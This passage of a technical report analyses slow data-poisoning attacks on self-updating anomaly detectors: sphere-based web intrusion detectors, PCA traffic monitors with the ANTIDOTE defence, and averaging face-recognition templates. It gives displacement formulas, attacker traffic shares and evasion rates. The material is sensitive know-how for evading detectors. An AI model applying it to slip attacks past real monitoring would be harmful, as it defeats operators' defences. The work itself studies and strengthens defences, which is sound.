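A greedy step moves one point by about $r$. For a window of 100 points, $r$ is a tenth of the sphere's radius in two dimensions, about a third in four, three quarters in sixteen and 95% in a hundred. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the most similar point is still quite different from the one that replaces it.

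The estimate explains the trend but not the exact slopes, because balls packed into a sphere leave gaps and the attacker picks the most favourable corner of the most favourable cell instead of an average one. The estimate also never exceeds one radius per step, so it cannot explain an attack faster than the one on average-out.

### A test on real web requests

Real requests lack the perfect regularity of the simulated data, so Kloft and Laskov took their honest data from a random sample of 2,950 of the 145,069 requests they had recorded. Their targets were 69 malicious requests from 20 exploits, which they generated with Metasploit, a standard toolkit for testing network security.

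They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. There are $256^3$ possible sequences, so the data formally had almost 17 million dimensions, but in samples of 1,000 honest requests, 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variance. That is still high enough that nearest-out should offer little protection, and they expected an attack on it to be about as fast as one on average-out.

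The test covered only nearest-out, since they considered the other rules easy to attack. They filled a window with 250 random honest requests and set the radius so that the sphere contained practically all of them. They then took one malicious request from each of the 20 exploits and, for each request, continued the poisoning until the detector accepted it as normal.

All 20 attacks succeeded, after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the window (5 to about 88 requests). The mean moved at about half the speed that the formula for average-out predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slowdown to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests. An attacker with a better method might lose less speed, so it would be risky for an operator to rely on the slowdown.

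The small window helped the attacker. At the server's recorded rate, its 250 requests cover only about 25 minutes of traffic. Covering a whole day would require a window of about 14,500 requests, and if the same percentages applied, the attacks would need between 290 and roughly 5,100 poisoned requests.

The test is also weaker evidence for the linear law than it seems. The authors conclude from it that an attacker can achieve linear progress on real data, and the points they plotted do lie close to a line. But they acknowledge that the logarithmic law is also almost straight over such short distances. When the attacker has added 35% as many points as the window holds, the linear law allows a displacement of 0.35 radii and the logarithmic law allows 0.30. The proof for average-out and the simulation for nearest-out are stronger evidence of linear growth over long distances.

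The test does show how close real targets can be. In a separate measurement with 1,000 honest requests, the most distant exploit was about 0.18 radii outside the sphere. With 250 points at the start, an attacker needs 45 poisoned points to cover that distance against average-out and 50 if the detector keeps every point. Keeping every point would hardly have protected this server, because the number of poisoned points required grows exponentially with distance and becomes prohibitive only for targets much further away.

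### Adapting and resisting

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, because the attacker's speed is inversely proportional to the window's size. But a larger window also slows the detector's adaptation to honest change by the same factor. Suppose honest traffic moves to a new centre and the sphere still accepts it. With average-out, each new point closes $1/n$ of the remaining gap, so the mean covers 63% of the distance after $n$ points and 95% after $3n$. An attacker moves the mean one radius with $n$ points and three radii with $3n$. Doubling the window doubles the number of points required in both cases.

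Nearest-out in low dimensions is probably not an exception. It resists the attack because old points on the far side of the sphere stay in the window, and they would stay just as long if the new points were honest.

When an honest shift in the data ends, the mean settles at the new centre. But an attacker places each point relative to the current mean, so he can keep moving the mean for as long as he supplies the data.

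The more recent *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* considers models that learn one task after another, with a penalty term designed to limit the harm from poisoned tasks. With an additional check from one task to the next, such a model still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An attacker who supplies every point in every round violates this condition because every round is poisoned. If honest points also arrive, they pull the mean back more strongly the further it has moved, while each poisoned point can move it by at most a fixed fraction of a radius.

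## When honest data keep arriving, the displacement has a ceiling (2010–2012)

If an attacker supplies a fixed share $\nu$ of the arriving points and the rest are honest, the mean moves on average no further than $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack continues. With 5% of the points, the attacker can move the mean on average by at most about a twentieth of a radius. Kloft and Laskov proved this in 2010 for a detector that accepts every honest point. They dropped that condition in their longer accounts. The ceiling then depends on the operator intervening, because a sphere that has moved far enough begins to reject the honest points that were limiting its movement.

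### Where push and pull balance

The proof is for average-out, the rule under which each accepted point replaces an imaginary point at the current mean. Each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and otherwise from the honest source, independently of earlier points. The average position of honest points is the mean at the start of the attack.

The attacker still does best by placing each point at the edge of the current sphere. In radii from the starting mean, that point lies at $D+1$ and replaces one at $D$, so it moves the mean forward by $1/n$. An honest point lies at 0 on average and also replaces one at $D$, so it moves the mean back by $D/n$. The expected change per arrival is therefore

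$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}$$

The push and the pull balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Starting from zero, the expected displacement after $i$ arrivals, honest and poisoned together, is

$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]$$

The term in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it. For a large window, it is close to $1 - e^{-(1-\nu)i/n}$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points reaches about 61% of his ceiling after $n$ points have arrived, and 94% after $3n$.

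The ceiling, measured in radii, equals the number of poisoned points per honest point. One poisoned point for every 19 honest ones (a share of 5%) gives 0.053 radii, one for every four (20%) gives 0.25, and equal numbers give one full radius. For small shares, the ceiling is barely larger than the share. It rises steeply only when poisoned points begin to outnumber honest ones, and it reaches nine radii at a share of 90%.

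A target $L$ radii from the original centre needs a displacement of $L-1$. Solving for the share gives

$$\nu \ge \frac{D}{1+D} = 1 - \frac{1}{L}$$

An attacker therefore needs to supply at least half of all arriving points to reach a target two radii out, and nine tenths to reach one ten radii out. With a smaller share, he can't reach the target by continuing the attack for longer.

### Luck around the average

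The ceiling applies to the expected displacement. In any particular attack, the mean moves irregularly, because the attacker may supply several points in a row or a run of honest points may fall in the direction he is pushing. Kloft and Laskov also bounded the variance, and their bound tends to zero as both the window and the number of arrivals grow.

They checked the result with a window of 100,000 points, an attacker who supplied 5% of arrivals, and honest points spread evenly over a disc. The average displacement across ten runs stayed close to the predicted curve over 500,000 arrivals.

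A smaller window would have given a less tidy picture. Late in an attack, the variance bound comes to

$$\frac{1+\nu^2}{(2n-1)(1-\nu)^2}$$

For a share of 5% and a window of 100,000, this bound allows a standard deviation of 0.002 radii, which is small compared with the ceiling of 0.053. For a window of 1,000 it allows 0.024, nearly half the ceiling. The bound assumes that honest points are spread as widely as possible along the attack direction, so the real standard deviation is often lower. Even so, an attacker who always knows where the mean is can wait for a favourable fluctuation and send his malicious request then. An operator with a small window should therefore leave a margin above the average displacement.

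### A detector that keeps everything has the same ceiling

Kloft and Laskov describe their ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than Nelson and Joseph's finding that an attacker needs exponential effort against a detector that never discards data. The comparison is a little unfair, because Nelson and Joseph assumed that every new point was poisoned. If honest points also arrive, their detector has the same ceiling. That last result is this report's own calculation and does not come from their papers.

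After $i$ arrivals, a detector that keeps everything holds $n+i$ points, so the next arrival moves the mean by

$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n+i+1}$$

on average. The numerator is the same as before, and so the balance point is too. Only the step size differs. In the windowed detector, $i$ steps of size $1/n$ add up to $i/n$, whereas here the steps shrink and add up to roughly $\ln(1+i/n)$. Putting this logarithm in place of $i/n$ gives, for large $n$,

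$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)^{-(1-\nu)}\right]$$

As $\nu$ approaches 1, the formula reduces to the logarithmic law, $\ln(1+i/n)$. For any smaller $\nu$, the displacement levels off. If the windowed detector needs $t$ windows' worth of arrivals to reach some displacement, the detector that keeps every point needs $e^t - 1$ times its initial number of points to arrive before it reaches the same displacement.

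| Attacker's share | Ceiling in radii | Arrivals to reach 90% of it, average-out | Arrivals to reach 90% of it, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 2.4 $n$ | 10.3 $n$ |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.9 $n$ | 16.8 $n$ |
| 50% | 1 | 4.6 $n$ | 99 $n$ |
| 90% | 9 | 23 $n$ | 10 billion $n$ |

When the attacker supplies 5% of the data, keeping every point only makes the attack take about four times as long. When the attacker supplies 90%, keeping every point makes the last part of the displacement unreachable in practice. So unlimited memory still protects a system that an attacker can flood, but it adds little where honest data dominate.

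The ordinary sliding window, oldest-out, also has the same ceiling. Its mean is the average of the points in the window. On average a share $\nu$ of those points are poisoned, and each of them lies at most one radius ahead of an earlier mean. If no earlier mean has passed $\nu/(1-\nu)$, the new one cannot pass it either, since

$$\nu\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} + 1\right) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies every new point can displace the estimate twice as fast under the sliding window, but this gives him no extra distance when honest data keep arriving. Kloft and Laskov did not prove a ceiling for nearest-out. Under that rule, an honest arrival usually replaces another honest point, which could leave poisoned points in the window for longer and raise their share above $\nu$.

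### How much the moving sphere adds

A more recent model makes it possible to separate the effect of the honest data from that of the moving sphere. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) also studies a mean that each arrival shifts by a constant fraction, where each arrival is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker sees the learner's whole history and reacts to it, but he has to choose his points from a fixed set. If that set were the original sphere, the mean would settle at a displacement of $\nu$ radii, instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ with the moving sphere. The difference is negligible when 5% of arrivals are poisoned (0.050 against 0.053), but when half are poisoned, the moving sphere doubles the displacement.

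Bose and colleagues compute upper limits on the long-run average harm from any attacker of this kind, with models trained on feedback from untrusted users in mind. One defence they consider is regularisation, which pulls the estimate towards a fixed value at every update. Applied to the sphere detector with a pull of strength $\sigma$ towards the starting mean, it would lower the ceiling to

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu+\sigma}$$

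With $\sigma = 0.1$, even an attacker who supplied every point could move the mean at most ten radii. For an attacker with 5% of the data, the ceiling falls only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.048 radii. The drawback is that when honest traffic shifts permanently, the mean stops 9% short of the new centre.

### A share that is small only on average

The proof treats $\nu$ as constant, but web traffic varies over the day. An attacker who supplies 5% of a day's requests could send them all at night, when few honest ones arrive to pull the mean back.

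For a large window, the formula for $E(D_i)$ can be rewritten in terms of $M$ poisoned and $H$ honest arrivals:

$$D \approx \frac{M}{H}\left(1 - e^{-H/n}\right)$$

The server that Kloft and Laskov recorded received about 14,500 requests a day. Adding 763 poisoned requests would make the attacker's share 5%. If he sent them all in an hour with only 200 honest requests, and the window held 1,000 points, the mean would move 0.69 radii in that hour, thirteen times the ceiling for a steady share of 5%. Honest traffic would move the mean back the next morning if the sphere still accepted that traffic, but the attacker needs the detector to accept his target only once.

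A window covering a day's traffic would have limited the displacement from the same burst to 0.05 radii. The ceiling therefore depends on the attacker's share of traffic over a period about as long as the window, and an operator who relies on it would want a window much longer than the quiet periods in the traffic.

### When the sphere loses its honest points

The analysis so far assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the sphere is. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption somewhat unrealistic and drop it in the second half of their analysis. As the sphere moves to the right, it eventually leaves behind the honest points on its left. Those points pull hardest against the attack, but they have no effect once the detector rejects them.

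A small example, calculated here, shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose the honest data lie on a line, half 0.9 radii to the left of the original centre and half 0.9 radii to the right, and the window is very large. The sphere covers both groups until the mean has moved 0.1 radii to the right. Beyond that, the entire left-hand group is outside the sphere.

With a share of 9%, the attacker's ceiling is 0.099. The mean stops just short of the critical distance, and the detector still accepts all honest points. With a share of 10% the ceiling would be 0.111, so the mean passes 0.1 on the way there. The detector now rejects half of the honest points, and the other half lie at 0.9, ahead of the mean. They pull it forward. The new balance is where

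$$\nu + \frac{1-\nu}{2}\,(0.9 - D) = 0$$

which gives

$$D = 0.9 + \frac{2\nu}{1-\nu} \approx 1.12$$

One additional percentage point of traffic multiplies the displacement by eleven. Just past the tipping point, the mean moves more than four times as fast as at the start of the attack, and honest data account for nearly four fifths of that movement.

The damage can also outlast the attack. If the attacker stops before the tipping point, honest points bring the mean back to where it started. If he stops afterwards, the mean settles at 0.9, in the middle of the only honest group the detector still accepts, and further retraining keeps it there.

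The threshold is less sharp with real windows. With a window of 1,000 points, the mean in this example would fluctuate by about 0.02 radii, so a share of 9% would soon push it past the tipping point as well. But most data have more than one dimension, and honest points off to the side stay inside the sphere for longer. A point 0.9 radii from the centre, at right angles to the attack, remains acceptable until the mean has moved 0.44 radii. Data spread through the sphere would also drop out gradually rather than half at a time. A real detector is closer to a tipping point when more of its honest points lie near the boundary on the side facing away from the target.

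### Stopping when false alarms rise

The runaway is visible because each honest point the detector rejects is a false alarm. In Kloft and Laskov's defence, the operator sets a limit $\alpha$ on the fraction of honest points that the detector may reject. If the fraction exceeds the limit, he treats this as a sign of an attack and restores a safe earlier state. In their 2010 technical report, he also switches off updating for a while. In the example on the line, any limit below 50% would take effect as soon as the mean passed 0.1.

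With the limit in place, rejected honest points can help the attacker in only two ways. First, up to a fraction $\alpha$ of them no longer pull the mean back, which weakens the pull from $D$ to $(1-\alpha)D$. Second, the rejected points tend to lie behind the sphere, so the accepted ones lie slightly ahead of the original centre on average. This bias is at most $\alpha$ radii, since no honest point starts more than one radius out. The expected change per arrival is then at most

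$$\frac{\nu + (1-\nu)\left[\alpha - (1-\alpha)D\right]}{n}$$

and setting it to zero gives the new ceiling:

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this is the old ceiling again. The table gives the new one for several limits.

| Attacker's share | No false alarms | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.108 |
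| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.105 |

A strict limit on false alarms weakens the original guarantee only slightly. A loose limit has the most effect when the attacker controls a small share of the data. Such an attacker's maximum displacement doubles if the operator tolerates 5% false alarms instead of none.

The proof needs the honest data to be symmetric about the original centre along the attack direction, so that restoring the safe state doesn't move the mean towards the target. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this symmetry can fail when the detector transforms its data with a kernel, and they use experiments to argue that the bound is still accurate.

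A similar limit appears in work on a different kind of detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural networks that monitor industrial plants and are retrained only on data that raised no alert. The attacker sends false sensor readings and must get the retrained network to accept his attack without making it raise alerts on clean validation data. Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of generating poisoned readings, which worked for only a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, none of the ten attacks they considered relevant succeeded. This is weaker evidence than a proven ceiling, because a better method might succeed where those two failed. But it suggests that the need to avoid alerts on clean data also constrains attackers of detectors for which nobody has a formula.

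### The share needed for twenty real exploits

Kloft and Laskov applied these ceilings to their recorded web requests and the 20 exploits. They computed a centre from 1,000 random honest requests, set the radius for a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, and measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere. The formula $\nu = D/(1+D)$ then gives the critical share, below which an attack should fail. They repeated this ten times with different samples, and the results hardly varied.

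The nearest exploit, an overflow in a web administration tool called ALT-N WebAdmin, was 0.058 radii outside the sphere and had a critical share of 5.5%. The most distant, an attack on the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, was 0.179 radii outside and had a critical share of 15.2%. Five of the 20 exploits needed less than 10% of traffic, and the other fifteen needed between 13% and 15.2%. (The journal article sums this up as 5 to 20%, and the conference paper as 5 to 15%, which fits the individual figures better.)

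They then simulated poisoning attacks for the two extremes against average-out.

| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Failed at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The journal article's text gives the failing share for WebAdmin as 0.45, a misprint for the 0.045 in its plot. The WebDAV attack also failed at 5% and 10%. For both attacks, the prediction lies between the share that failed and the share that succeeded, and Kloft and Laskov call the bounds surprisingly tight.

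The agreement is good evidence for the formula, but the simulation satisfied the formula's main assumption by design. In the setup described for the false alarm tests, honest points were drawn at random from a fixed pool of 500 requests, so honest traffic never drifted and had no quiet hours. The outcomes also don't show that the false alarm limit had any effect, since the ceiling without it predicts the same successes and failures.

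The published critical shares also use the simple formula, which leaves out $\alpha$. With the limit of 0.5% that Kloft and Laskov recommend, the full bound guarantees safety only up to a share of 14.8% for the WebDAV exploit and 5.0% for WebAdmin. The differences are small, but an operator who wants a guarantee would have to use the lower figures.

How hard it is to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a highly visible site, producing so much traffic would probably be far too expensive for an attacker. It would not have been on the server they recorded, which received 14,500 honest requests a day, or about ten a minute. An attacker could reach the critical share for the most distant exploit with about 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. For the nearest exploit, about 840 a day would be enough. The attacker would need slightly more than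 this, because at exactly the critical share the mean approaches the required displacement without reaching it. At 16%, the formula predicts that the attack would succeed for the WebDAV exploit after about three and a half windows' worth of arrivals.

The ceiling therefore protects busy sites much better than quiet ones. An operator also cannot simply choose $\nu$. Kloft and Laskov say that a limit on the attacker's traffic is not enough protection by itself because it is passive, which was one of their reasons for adding the false alarm limit.

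### Choosing and measuring the limit

The limit must be loose enough that updating does not stop almost permanently, but strict enough to block an attack. To choose it, Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack with various attacker shares and recorded the highest false alarm rate within 10,000 attack steps over ten runs. They measured the rate on 500 honest requests held out of training. Based on these runs, they chose a limit of 0.5%, five times the false alarm rate for which they had set the radius.

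Five hundred requests is a small sample for measuring such a low rate. A limit of 0.5% corresponds to 2.5 rejected requests, so the alarm sounds at the third. If the true rate were 1%, twice the limit, a single check would still miss it about one time in eight. If the true rate were a harmless 0.1%, about one independent check in seventy would raise a false alarm, so an operator who checks after every retraining would see false alarms fairly often.

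A larger sample takes time to collect. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 19,000 honest requests, or nearly 32 hours of traffic on this server. Kloft and Laskov similarly suggest that the detector store new data in a cache, for 24 hours say, and train on them only once there are enough for a confident estimate. They point out that a busy site collects enough data much sooner. The drawback of waiting is that the model can't adapt during the delay, though it also avoids learning from poisoned points in that time.

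The operator has a harder time knowing which of the stored requests are honest. The false alarm rate is the fraction of honest requests that the detector rejects, but the operator sees honest and malicious requests mixed together. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov knew the source of every request, so they could set 500 honest ones aside. A real operator could use an old, trusted sample, but as ordinary traffic changes, a detector that correctly adapts to it will reject more and more of that sample. A recent sample avoids this problem, but the operator has to assume that it contains none of the attacker's requests.

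*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a general version of this difficulty for controllers that work directly from recorded data. If a detector labels some clean dataset attack-free, it also labels some poisoned dataset attack-free. No detector can therefore certify the absence of poisoning from the data alone. The paper mentions a sufficiently long attack-free interval as one assumption that could help. The proof does not carry over directly to the sphere, because its attacker can change unprotected data arbitrarily and is stronger than one who can only add points. But the false alarm limit also depends on trusted data. Kloft and Laskov assume a clean training set at the start, and without one there would be no safe state to restore.

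### Setting off the alarm on purpose

If the operator stops updating under attack, an attacker may aim to make him freeze or reset the sphere at will, rather than to move it to a target. Kravchik and Shabtai class deliberately causing false alarms as an availability attack. Kloft and Laskov mention a related attack, in which someone sends so much junk that the operator gets annoyed by the alarms and turns the system off, but they leave such attacks outside their analysis.

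How much traffic the attacker needs for this depends on how the operator measures the false-alarm rate. If the operator counts every rejected request as a possible false alarm, 58 extra junk requests a day would raise the rate from its normal 0.1% of this server's traffic to 0.5%. Those requests could lie anywhere outside the sphere, so the attacker wouldn't need to know where the mean is. If the operator instead tests the sphere on a trusted sample, junk outside the sphere has no effect, and the attacker has to move the mean far enough that honest points fall outside the sphere. This takes a substantial share of the traffic, about 9% in the example on the line.

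Once updating stops, ordinary changes in honest traffic help the attacker, because they raise the frozen model's false alarm rate even if he sends nothing more. Restoring an old state can make this worse if honest traffic has shifted since then, because the restored sphere's false alarm rate may exceed the limit immediately. The rule uses only the rejection of honest points, which can result from either a shift or an attack, so someone has to inspect the rejected requests to decide which it was.

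## Slow poisoning of principal components and biometric templates (2009–2020)

The exact laws describe a mean, but many systems learn something more complicated from incoming data. Some network monitors learn which combinations of traffic levels are normal, and some face recognition systems update their record of a person each time they recognise that person. An attacker can shift both kinds of estimate gradually. The laws for the mean apply almost unchanged to the simplest face templates. Attacks on network monitors have been studied in experiments, but the work described here includes no formula for an attack that lasts many weeks.

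### A monitor that learns how traffic varies

Operators of backbone networks want to detect denial-of-service attacks crossing their networks. These attacks flood a target with traffic to overwhelm it. Ideally, operators would measure every flow, the traffic from one entry point to one exit point, but in practice they measure only the total traffic on each link, which combines many flows. Abilene, a US backbone network, had 12 access points and therefore 144 flows, but the monitor used 54 link totals, recorded every five minutes.

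Each recording is a point in a space of 54 dimensions. The points fill very little of that space, because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes this variation with a series of components. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four components captured most of the variance. The monitor uses the four-dimensional subspace that they span through the mean as its model of normal traffic.

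The detector, which Lakhina and colleagues proposed in 2004, splits each new measurement into a part in this subspace and a residual at right angles to it. It raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A flood along one flow adds traffic to every link on its route in proportions that ordinary traffic rarely produces, and much of the added traffic therefore ends up in the residual. Nelson found only two flows, both between Chicago and Los Angeles, so close to the normal subspace that an attacker could probably have flooded them without any poisoning.

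### Why extra variance tilts the subspace

PCA treats whatever varies a lot as normal. An attacker who plans to flood a network flow can therefore send extra traffic, which Nelson calls chaff, along that flow while the monitor is collecting training data. The monitor records one measurement every five minutes regardless of the traffic, so this attacker shifts existing data points, whereas the attacker of the sphere detector adds new ones. The budget here is a volume of traffic.

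A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose ordinary traffic varies only along a horizontal axis, the target flow points straight up, and the detector keeps one component. On clean data that component is the horizontal axis, so the whole of a flood goes into the residual. Now suppose the attacker varies his chaff by $b$ units for every unit by which ordinary traffic varies. The points then lie on a line of slope $b$, PCA learns that line as normal, and each unit of flood leaves a residual of only

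$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

This is 0.71 with $b=1$ and 0.45 with $b=2$. At $b=2$, a flood can therefore be 2.2 times as large before it sets off the same alarm.

The timing of chaff matters because variance depends on squared deviations from the mean. If we ignore the small shift in the mean, adding 5 units of chaff to a measurement already 10 units above the mean raises its squared deviation from 100 to 225, while adding 5 units to a measurement at the mean raises it only from 0 to 25. An attacker who can see when traffic is high can therefore increase the variance more with the same volume of chaff.

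Nelson wrote the search for the best chaff as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises the size of the undetected flood for a given total volume of chaff. He could not solve it analytically, so he solved a simplified version that assumes traffic varies equally in every direction within the normal subspace, which he acknowledges is not true of real traffic. In the simplified solution, the attacker puts all his chaff on the links of the target flow and none on the large flows that dominate the components. The resulting attack is strong, but there is no proof that it is optimal.

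A proof does exist for a different attacker. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, consider someone who sees the whole dataset and may edit all of it once, as long as the total size of his changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays below a limit $\eta$. Their simplest case has few data points, a subspace that contains them all, and an edit of rank one, a class that includes altering a single point. The largest angle through which the attacker can turn the subspace is then

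$$\theta = \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value, a measure of how far the data extend in their weakest direction. A budget of half of $\sigma$ turns the subspace by 30 degrees, and any budget above $\sigma$ turns it by a right angle, which is as far as it can go. When the subspace leaves out some of the variation, as the network monitor's does, the answer depends on both the weakest direction it keeps and the strongest one it drops.

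By contrast, an attacker with enough points can move the mean any distance. However, the theorem covers only one edit, with no retraining. It also allows the attacker to lower values, whereas an attacker who sends chaff can only raise them.

### One week of chaff

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested such attacks on this detector in *Antidote*, and Nelson's dissertation describes the tests in detail. They used Abilene traffic from two consecutive weeks in August 2004. They trained the detector on the first week, with or without chaff. In the second week, they simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute slot, about 290,000 floods in all, and measured the evasion rate, which is the fraction of floods the detector missed. They chose these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them, which favours the defender.

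The attackers differed in what they knew. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker watched the traffic at the entry point he controlled and added chaff when it exceeded a set level, adding more the further it rose. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. No real attacker has these powers, and Nelson included this one only to explore the limits of the method.

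Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% under the locally informed attack and 38% under the globally informed one. The uninformed attack had the least effect. With a 30% increase, the globally informed attacker evaded detection about 90% of the time, although Nelson thinks an operator would probably notice that much additional traffic.

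With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms was already close to that of random guessing, so adjusting the alarm threshold would not have made it effective.

### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, changes two parts of the detector. First, it measures spread by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 222. A few extreme measurements therefore have little influence on which directions the detector treats as normal.

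ANTIDOTE approximates the direction of greatest median absolute deviation using PCA-GRID, a search method Croux and colleagues published in 2007, because there is no efficient way to find that direction exactly. PCA-GRID starts with one candidate direction, tries a grid of angles between that candidate and each axis, keeps the best, and repeats the search over a narrower range. After finding a direction, it removes that component from the data and looks for the next one. It also centres the data on a multidimensional version of the median.

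The second change is to set the threshold from a Laplace distribution fitted to the residuals. The original formula assumes that residuals are normally distributed, but very large residuals were more common on Abilene than they would be under a normal distribution. With the robust subspace, that formula set the threshold far too low and would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and ANTIDOTE estimates its centre and width from medians, which chaff cannot easily inflate.

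In the one-week test, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as the original PCA detector at every level of chaff. Nelson also compared the detectors by the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Without chaff, ANTIDOTE scored slightly below PCA, a difference he calls insignificant. At 5% chaff it already scored higher, and the gap widened as chaff increased. PCA remained slightly better on a few flows, but both detectors were nearly perfect on those.

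These results probably overstate ANTIDOTE's robustness, because nobody in this study designed chaff to defeat the median absolute deviation. The globally informed attack was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, as one would expect of an attack designed for a different detector. In 2010 Nelson listed the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, though he thought it unlikely that any attack could completely ruin a detector built on robust estimates.

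### Boiling the frog

The monitor retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding the time slots it flagged as anomalous, so a large dose of chaff may never enter the training data. Nelson's "boiling frog" attack starts with a small amount and increases it each week. Each retraining tilts the subspace a little, which lets more chaff pass unflagged the following week, much as a shifted sphere accepts points further out.

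Nelson ran this attack on simulated traffic. He fitted daily and weekly cycles to each Abilene flow, added random noise and occasional harmless surges, and kept the underlying pattern constant from week to week. Traffic in the real six-month record changed so much that the PCA detector often performed badly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. He argues that an attack that works under these ideal conditions would probably work in messier ones too. That seems reasonable, but weekly retraining on real traffic already seems to have produced a poor detector.

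He tried four weekly growth factors, with chaff from the locally informed attacker.

| Weekly growth factor | Floods missed by PCA | Chaff rejected by PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE | Chaff rejected by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Rises slowly over many weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after 10 weeks | About 9% |
| 1.02 | Over 50% after 10 weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after 10 weeks | About 9% |
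| 1.05 | 50% after 3 weeks | About 5% | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Rises over the weeks |
| 1.15 | Over 70% after 3 weeks | High at first, near 5% after a month | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Rises to most of it within a few weeks |

The PCA detector rejected much of the fastest schedule's chaff at first, but after a month it was too contaminated to recognise the chaff. ANTIDOTE's subspace, by contrast, hardly followed the chaff, so the doses stood out more as they grew, and the detector rejected enough of them for the evasion rate to fall again. Slow schedules remained the greater problem for ANTIDOTE, because its evasion rate under them rose slowly and only seemed to level off eventually.

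It is less clear how much traffic the attacker saves by being patient. Nelson points out that a one-week attack needs an 18% increase in traffic to reach an evasion rate of 50%, whereas the gradual attack gets there with 5% growth a week for three weeks. But he describes the growth factor both as a multiplier on the amount of chaff and as the weekly increase in the links' average traffic. On the second definition, 5% a week compounds to 16% after three weeks, which is only slightly less than 18%. The slow attack would then mainly help the attacker avoid notice. The comparison is rough in any case, because one figure comes from real traffic and the other from a simulation.

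These runs don't establish a growth law either. A mean retrained this way can move at most one radius per week, but for the subspace we have only evasion rates measured on a few schedules. Nobody has shown that geometric growth is the best schedule.

### Face templates that average

A face recognition system stores a template of each user, made from images taken at enrolment. People age, grow beards and stand in different light, so some systems update the template with images that they have accepted during use. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, examined a system whose template is the average of $n$ images, each reduced to a short list of numbers by PCA. The system calculates a similarity score from the distance between a new image and the template, and it updates the template if the score is at least $\theta$. Their score is one divided by one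 plus the distance, so this condition means that the image lies within

$$r = \frac{1}{\theta} - 1$$

of the template. This is the sphere detector again. PCA serves here only to describe the images, and the system does not retrain it.

The attacker shows the camera a series of printed fake faces while claiming to be the victim. He wants to move the victim's template until the system recognises his own face without a fake. If $d$ is the distance between his template and the victim's, replacing the victim's template with his own takes at least $n(e^{d/r}-1)$ images if the system keeps every image, and $nd/r$ if it uses average-out. (The paper prints $\theta$ in place of $r$ in both expressions, apparently by mistake.) Biggio and colleagues took the optimal attack from the results for the mean, so the optimality proof still holds as long as the attacker can produce an image for each point he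 needs. This is fairly easy with this kind of PCA, because a blend of two images maps to a point on the line between the points for those images.

The experiment used 40 people with 60 webcam images each, every pair of attacker and victim, and templates of ten images. With average-out, most attackers replaced the victim's template completely after 10 to 20 fake faces. The linear formula then puts the attacker's and victim's faces about one to two radii apart. For the same distances, the exponential formula, which applies when every image is kept, gives about 17 to 64 images. The attack did take much longer in the experiment when every image was kept. Halving the template to five images halved the number of fakes needed under both rules.

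The attacker can gain access before completing the attack. After five fakes under average-out, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10 to 20% of the time, up from about 1% before the attack, and still recognised the victim almost as well as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker about half the time for most victims, but had also begun to reject many of the victims.

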